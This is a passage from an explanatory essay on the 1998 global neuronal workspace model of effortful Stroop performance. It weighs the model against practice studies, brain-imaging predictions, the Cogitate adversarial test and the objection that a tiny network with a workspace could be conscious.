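The learning rate matters most, because errors also train the processors. Suppose the network wrongly answers "red" to the word "red" in green ink. The reward is negative, so the word-to-name connection for red weakens because both of its units were active, and the color-to-name connection for green strengthens because its naming unit was inactive. Enough errors would teach the processors the task without the workspace. With a high learning rate, this might happen before the search succeeded. In the reported run, errors followed lapses, which shows that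 the rate was low enough for the workspace to matter but not what range of rates would give the same result. A run with the workspace disconnected would have helped to determine that range, but the paper doesn't describe one.

### Practice in the simulation and in people

Psychologists can test one consequence of routinization. If practice at naming ink colors weakens the word-to-name connections, it should make people worse at reading color words, at least when the ink color conflicts with the word.

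John Ridley Stroop's third experiment seems to support this. MacLeod (1991) recounts in *Half a Century of Research on the Stroop Effect* that 32 people practiced naming the ink color of conflicting words for eight days. Their time for a card of 50 words fell from 49.6 to 32.8 seconds. Their time to read words in conflicting ink rose from 19.4 seconds before practice to 34.8 seconds after, but fell to 22.0 seconds on a second test.

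Weakened connections don't easily explain such a quick recovery. The participants had named 1,600 ink colors, yet the new interference was nearly gone after they had read about 200 words. In the model, a connection gains and loses strength at the same learning rate, so weakened connections should take longer to recover.

Two other explanations fit the recovery better. Dulaney and Rogers (1994), in *Mechanisms Underlying Reduction in Stroop Interference With Practice*, attributed part of young adults' improvement to a "reading suppression response" developed with practice. In the model, this would be a descending signal that persists for a while and leaves the reading connections intact. The other explanation is the difficulty of switching between the two tasks. Later research supports this explanation over practice, according to *An Information-Theoretic Account of Semantic Interference in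 Word Production*.

A more thorough training study found no harm to reading. MacLeod (1998), in *Training on integrated versus separated Stroop tasks*, had 12 students name colors in 288 trials a day for ten days. Half of them saw words printed in color, and for them the slowing caused by a conflicting word shrank from 167 to 56 milliseconds. Their reading of plain white words also became faster, from 455 to 405 milliseconds, and conflicting ink still had almost no effect on their reading. MacLeod thought the result might differ from Stroop's because Stroop used whole cards of conflicting words, while the students saw single items of mixed types.

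A defender of the model could reply that the students kept reading between sessions, which would have rebuilt any connections weakened by the training, whereas the simulated network got no such practice. This is a fair point, but it means that the simulation's way of making the task automatic, in which the color route overtakes the word route, may rarely occur in people who can read.

Interference is also harder to eliminate in people. In *Practice makes better?*, Najenson, Zaks-Ohayon and colleagues (2025) gave 32 students four sessions of 600 trials over three weeks, with button presses instead of spoken answers. The difference in response time between conflicting and matching words shrank but did not disappear, falling from 38 to 18 milliseconds in a group that saw mostly words and from 76 to 24 in a group that saw mostly neutral symbols. The simulated processors took over the whole task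 in fewer than 200 trials, but the simulation produced no reaction times, so we can't tell whether some slowing remained there too.

In *Word reading practice reduces Stroop interference in children*, a study of 92 adults and 109 children in grades 4 and 5, the children showed less interference after they practiced reading color words. In the model, this practice should strengthen the word route and so increase interference. Practice at naming the colors of neutral items, which should have strengthened the color route, did not change interference in either age group. The researchers concluded that interference depends on how long it takes to block the reading response. A fast reader may finish reading the word sooner and so block it sooner. The 1998 model suppresses the word, but the speed of that suppression does not depend on how well the network reads.

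## How the model has fared against tests and objections

The 1998 model proposes that the workspace consists of cortical neurons with long-range axons. Its main prediction is that the areas that become active during conscious effort are those with the strongest long-distance connections. Dehaene and colleagues also used their simulation to predict when those areas should be active. Brain imaging partly supports these predictions, but the largest test so far, from 2025, was of the broader theory of consciousness that grew out of the model.

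### Eight predictions about brain activity

The simulated workspace units behaved in eight characteristic ways, and Dehaene and colleagues expected areas rich in workspace neurons to do the same. They argued that the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex already fitted this profile:

| Predicted workspace activity | Evidence cited in 1998 |
|---|---|
| Absent during routine tasks | Activity in both areas falls as a task becomes automatic |
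| Appears suddenly with a new, nonroutine task | Activity in both areas recovers at once in a new situation |
| Varies partly at random early in learning | The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex is active when people search for a new card-sorting rule |
| High and stable during an effortful task that is known but not yet routine | Both areas are active in effortful tasks, including the Stroop task, and more so in harder ones |
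| Decreases during routinization | The same fall with practice |
| Returns sharply after an error | The anterior cingulate becomes active in close step with errors |
| Present during the delay of a delayed-response task | Both areas stay active through the delay |
| Temporarily mobilizes processors through descending connections | Relevant areas farther back in the brain respond more strongly when people focus their attention |

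These experiments all predate the model, and Dehaene had worked on one of the error studies himself. The model therefore agrees with results the three researchers already knew, which is weaker support than a successful prediction. The match is also uneven. The evidence on errors concerns only the anterior cingulate, and the evidence on rule search only the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. Finding activity during a search does not show that its pattern varies from trial to trial, and finding that activity falls with practice does not show that it disappears.

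The main prediction is about a correlation across the cortex, so two matching regions cannot establish it. A proper test would measure connections and activity in many areas, including well-connected areas that might show little activity during effortful tasks.

Brain activity at rest is a difficulty for the 1998 model, which predicts that workspace activity drops when nothing demands effort. Changeux and Dehaene note that a network of medial prefrontal, parietal, temporal and posterior cingulate areas is active when people are awake but at rest. They count this in the theory's favor, because a 2005 version of the model predicts strong spontaneous activity wherever workspace neurons are common. The activity at rest might come from idle thoughts occupying the workspace. But people's thoughts also wander during routine tasks, so by that explanation the workspace should be active then too, contrary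 to the first prediction in the table.

Almost any account of effort implies that the prefrontal cortex works harder on hard tasks, so some of the paper's other predictions would better distinguish its model from rival theories. Dehaene and colleagues suggested that scans fine enough to resolve the layers of the cortex might show different patterns in the same area during automatic and effortful tasks. They also predicted two classes of inhibitory neuron, which electrical recordings could distinguish. "Gating" neurons should be active when the workspace suppresses a processor, and should scale down the firing of their targets. "Processing" neurons should be active during any work in an area, automatic or effortful, and should subtract from their targets' input.

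The last group of predictions concerned chemistry, including that workspace neurons should be specific targets of the pathways that carry reward and vigilance signals. Dehaene and colleagues proposed studying animals with altered receptors to trace the circuits. Changeux and Dehaene later described mice that lack one part of a receptor for acetylcholine, a chemical messenger involved in arousal. The mice behaved more rigidly than normal ones and explored their surroundings less closely. Exploration and responses to reward recovered when researchers restored the missing part in the ventral tegmental area, a source of dopamine in the midbrain. This links flexible behavior to reward signals, as the model requires, but because the repair was outside the cortex, it does not show that workspace neurons decode the signals.

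### The hidden four-key code

A later experiment resembled the search phase of the simulation. In *Dynamics of prefrontal and cingulate activity during a reward-based logical deduction task* (2006), Landmann, Dehaene and colleagues scanned people who had to discover a hidden sequence of four keys by trial and error and then repeat it. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen.

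Changeux and Dehaene illustrate the task with the code A-D-B-C. The person tries D and then B, both wrong, before finding that A comes first. After A, neither B nor C works. If no key occurs twice, D must be second, and the person can deduce this before pressing it. The experiment therefore measured both responses to feedback and the internal deductions that Changeux and Dehaene call auto-evaluation.

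When a search began, a large network suddenly became active on both sides of the brain, including parietal, prefrontal and cingulate areas and the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex involved in action and reward. The activity collapsed when people began repeating the sequence. The searches that Changeux and Dehaene plot lasted from 4 to 13 trials. Activity fell early if a person could deduce the sequence without waiting for the reward. Landmann and colleagues also found signs that the network computed the difference between expected and actual rewards.

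The sudden onset fits the model well, but it also fits many other theories, because searching differs from repeating in the number of errors, the surprise and the reasoning involved. The collapse is harder to explain than Changeux and Dehaene allow. In the simulation, the workspace stayed active after the network found the rule, until the processors had learned the task through many more trials. A person who has only just found a four-key code has had little chance to make it routine, so the fourth prediction in the table suggests that activity should be high during the first repetitions. A defender could answer that repeating four keys doesn't conflict with a strong habit like reading. But something still has to hold the new sequence in memory, and in the model the workspace does that too.

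### From effort to conscious perception

By 2001 the theory was being applied to a different question. Dehaene and Naccache (2001), in *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness*, asked what distinguishes information people can report being conscious of from information the brain processes without their knowledge. They began with evidence of how much the brain can do unconsciously. In one of their own experiments, people judged whether a number was larger or smaller than five. Just before it, another number appeared, masked so that nobody saw it. People answered faster the closer the hidden number was to the visible one, and the hidden number also activated the motor cortex. All the processing from recognizing a digit to preparing a hand movement had happened unconsciously.

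The 1998 paper had already used this experiment to argue that processors can work without the workspace. Dehaene and Naccache added evidence about attention. Some patients with damage to the right parietal lobe can see an object on their left when it appears alone, but report nothing there if a second object appears on the right. The stimulus on the left is equally strong in both cases, so its strength alone cannot determine whether patients report it. Dehaene and Naccache concluded that information becomes conscious when attention amplifies the neurons representing it and draws them into coherent activity across the brain. They thought this activity probably has to remain stable for at least about 100 milliseconds.

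In the 1998 model, amplification by workspace neurons helped a weak response override a strong one. The new theory keeps this mechanism but uses it to explain whether a person sees a stimulus. Researchers therefore no longer had to compare a hard task with an easy one. They could show participants the same stimulus many times and compare the trials on which participants saw it with those on which they did not.

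In 2003, Dehaene, Claire Sergent and Changeux built a model of the attentional blink, in which people who have just noticed one target often miss a second that appears 100 to 500 milliseconds later. As Changeux and Dehaene describe it, the network has four levels, from early visual areas to higher association areas. Its neurons fire separate impulses, and each simulated column of cortex contains 80 excitatory and 40 inhibitory cells. Signals travel upward through fast receptors and back down through slower ones.

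The first target sets off a burst of firing that climbs to the top level. Signals then return from the top and, about 80 milliseconds later, produce sustained firing in the lower levels. In the model, the person does not see a second target that arrives during this activity, because it excites the two lower levels but cannot enter the upper two, where the targets inhibit each other.

Sergent and Dehaene tested the model's sharp threshold by asking people to rate how clearly they had seen the second of two targets, a word, by moving a cursor along a continuous scale. People mostly reported seeing it or not seeing it, with little in between. Brain responses were the same in both cases until about 270 milliseconds, then diverged. These results support the threshold. But seeing a word also lets people remember it and prepare their report, so the late activity could partly reflect these steps.

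Dehaene and Changeux extended the spiking model in 2005 to include spontaneous activity, which the brain generates by itself. Raising vigilance made it easier for a weak stimulus to trigger sustained firing. But very strong spontaneous activity could block even a clear stimulus, which they compared to a person lost in thought failing to notice something in plain view. Changeux and Dehaene credit the 2005 paper, rather than the 2003 one, with the term "ignition".

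Even with the new spiking models, Changeux and Dehaene still needed the coarse kind to simulate a whole task and learning from reward. The spiking models produce firing patterns and brain waves that researchers can compare with recordings, but they cover only part of the workspace, contain no reward network and do not carry out a task. As of 2008, Changeux and Dehaene had no single simulation in which realistic neurons both ignite and learn the Stroop task. Evidence for ignition in perception cannot fill this gap, because it does not show that an ignited pattern would amplify the right processors and suppress the wrong ones.

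### The Cogitate experiment

The Cogitate consortium ran the largest test of the later theory, comparing it with integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself as a unified whole and places it mainly in the back of the cortex. Proponents of both theories, including Dehaene, agreed in advance on the predictions and on what would count as passing. Researchers committed to neither theory collected and analyzed the data. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, published in *Nature*.

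The researchers scanned 120 of the 256 participants with fMRI, recorded the brain's magnetic fields in 102, and recorded from electrodes inside the brains of the other 34, who were patients with epilepsy. Everyone saw clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. In some blocks they watched for a particular face and a particular object, and in others for a letter and a letter-like shape. The other two categories in each block were irrelevant to the task, so Ferrante and colleagues could use them to study what the brain does when people see something they do not have to report.

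The results partly supported Global Neuronal Workspace theory. A computer program using recordings from electrodes in the prefrontal cortex could distinguish faces from objects with about 70% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. It worked even when the researchers trained it on irrelevant pictures and tested it on relevant ones. The information was present for only 0.2 to 0.4 seconds, as the theory predicts for a brief ignition. But accuracy in the back of the cortex was above 95%, and Ferrante and colleagues found no trace in the prefrontal cortex of which particular face or object a person was seeing. They could detect the direction a face was turned only in the magnetic recordings, with 35% accuracy against a chance level of 33%, and that signal may have come from other areas.

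The theory's clearest failure was its prediction of a second ignition when a picture disappears. It expects one because the person's experience changes from a face to a blank screen. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when a picture appeared, but none showed the predicted combination of responses at its appearance and disappearance. The same analysis found that combination at 10 electrodes in visual areas. A looser search found one prefrontal electrode that responded at both moments, but earlier than predicted. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a later discussion of the experiment, concludes that insensitive measurements cannot explain the missing response. Ferrante and colleagues more cautiously call this explanation unlikely and acknowledge that they had no recordings from single neurons.

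Results on long-distance communication were mixed. The measure both sides had chosen beforehand, which tracks whether two areas oscillate in step, did not support the workspace prediction. An exploratory measure based on signal strength did show brief links, at the predicted time, between the prefrontal cortex and areas that respond to faces or objects. The researchers turned to this measure after the planned one had failed, so the result needs to be confirmed in a new experiment.

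Proponents of integrated information theory concluded that the back of the cortex is sufficient for consciousness, and that neither the prefrontal cortex nor global broadcasting is necessary. They conceded that their prediction of sustained synchrony in the back of the cortex had failed. Their conclusion goes beyond the data. All the participants had a working prefrontal cortex, so finding more information in the back of the cortex does not show that people could see without a prefrontal cortex.

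Defenders of the workspace theory could argue that participants paid little attention to the moment a picture vanished, since the task never asked about it. Dehaene and Naccache had treated attention as necessary for consciousness, so an unattended ending need not cause ignition. Ferrante and colleagues reply in effect that the change to a blank screen was plainly part of people's experience, and that the workspace should have represented it somehow. An experiment in which people judge how long each picture lasts could help settle this, because they would have to attend to its end. Recordings in animals may help with the lack of single-neuron data. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out plans to test both theories in monkeys and mice.

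The missing response at the end of a picture matters little for the 1998 model, which does not predict a second burst of activity when a stimulus disappears. Workspace activity can continue after the stimulus is gone, which lets the network delay its response. The 1998 paper also does not claim that every conscious detail reaches the prefrontal cortex, and the model may even fit the lack of detail there better than its successor does. To solve the Stroop task, the workspace has to favor the processor for color over the one for words, and the processors can keep track of the particular color. The links between distant areas bear only indirectly on the 1998 prediction of long-distance coherence, because the experiment did not vary effort.

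The prefrontal response to irrelevant pictures would count against the 1998 model's claim that workspace activity reflects effort, and in favor of the later theory, if it came from workspace neurons. Recognizing a face is routine, and in the model routine processing does not need the workspace. The evidence isn't decisive, because prefrontal areas can also contain processors and because the participants were watching for rare targets, which takes some effort.

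### Could a tiny network be conscious?

Another objection, which does not depend on brain data, is that if consciousness consists in making information available through a workspace, a very small network with a workspace should be conscious, which most people find absurd. Michael Herzog, Michael Esfeld and Wulfram Gerstner raised this problem for theories of consciousness in 2007, and Adrien Doerig, Aaron Schurger and Herzog later included it among the tests that any such theory should pass.

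The Stroop simulation, for example, has a functioning workspace, yet nobody supposes that the program felt effort when it named the ink color.

Dehaene and colleagues wrote in 1998 that they did not aim at an "exhaustive description" of a conscious workspace. This is an adequate defense of that paper, since they offered a mechanism for effortful tasks and said only that its intense activity "might be associated with" a feeling of effort. They did not claim that the mechanism is sufficient for feelings, and a simulation can reproduce it without reproducing every condition for having them.

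The same reply is a much weaker defense of the later theory. Dehaene and Naccache proposed that the global availability of information is what people experience as a conscious state, which is a claim about what consciousness is. To deny that the small network is conscious, they would have to say what it lacks. Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux listed several missing features in 1998, including novelty detection and a representation of the self, but a programmer could add a simple version of each and still have a small network. Requiring a minimum number of neurons would exclude the network, but the theory gives no reason to choose any particular number.

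Changeux and Dehaene's 2008 review suggests a different answer, that consciousness comes in degrees. They place mice and rats at a level of "minimal consciousness", citing their cycles of sleep and waking, long-term memories and exploratory behavior. Of these, the Stroop network has only a crude kind of exploration among its own patterns, so it falls below the lowest level they describe. But they also call the levels landmarks on a continuum, which does not by itself rule out a trace of consciousness in something simpler than a mouse. The theory's proponents could accept that possibility or limit the theory to brains. If they limit it, the theory may still explain human consciousness, but it cannot be used to determine which machines are conscious.

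Small networks can also help make the theory more exact, as Larissa Albantakis argued in 2025. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) describes a language model with only 6.9 million parameters, built to test whether its modules use what they receive through a workspace or merely pass it on. One module stores who holds each object and another stores where each person is, so the question "Where is the football?" requires both. Suppose Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. The experiment replaced the first module's message with one from another story, in which Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. A module that ignored the message would still answer "room", and one that passed on a finished answer would say "kitchen". Only a module that combined the new name with its own record would say "hospital". The model gave this combined answer in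 97.2% of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4% without the replacement. The message changed which record the second module looked up, much as descending signals in the 1998 model change what a processor contributes. Other networks with a workspace behaved differently. In one design, swapping the broadcast changed none of 2,048 answers, and of two models that differed only in their training data, one passed answers on and the other combined information. Building a workspace into a network is therefore poor evidence that the network uses it as the theory requires. The test can exclude some small networks on these grounds, but the 6.9-million-parameter model passes it, so the objection remains for any theory that treats this use of information as sufficient for consciousness.
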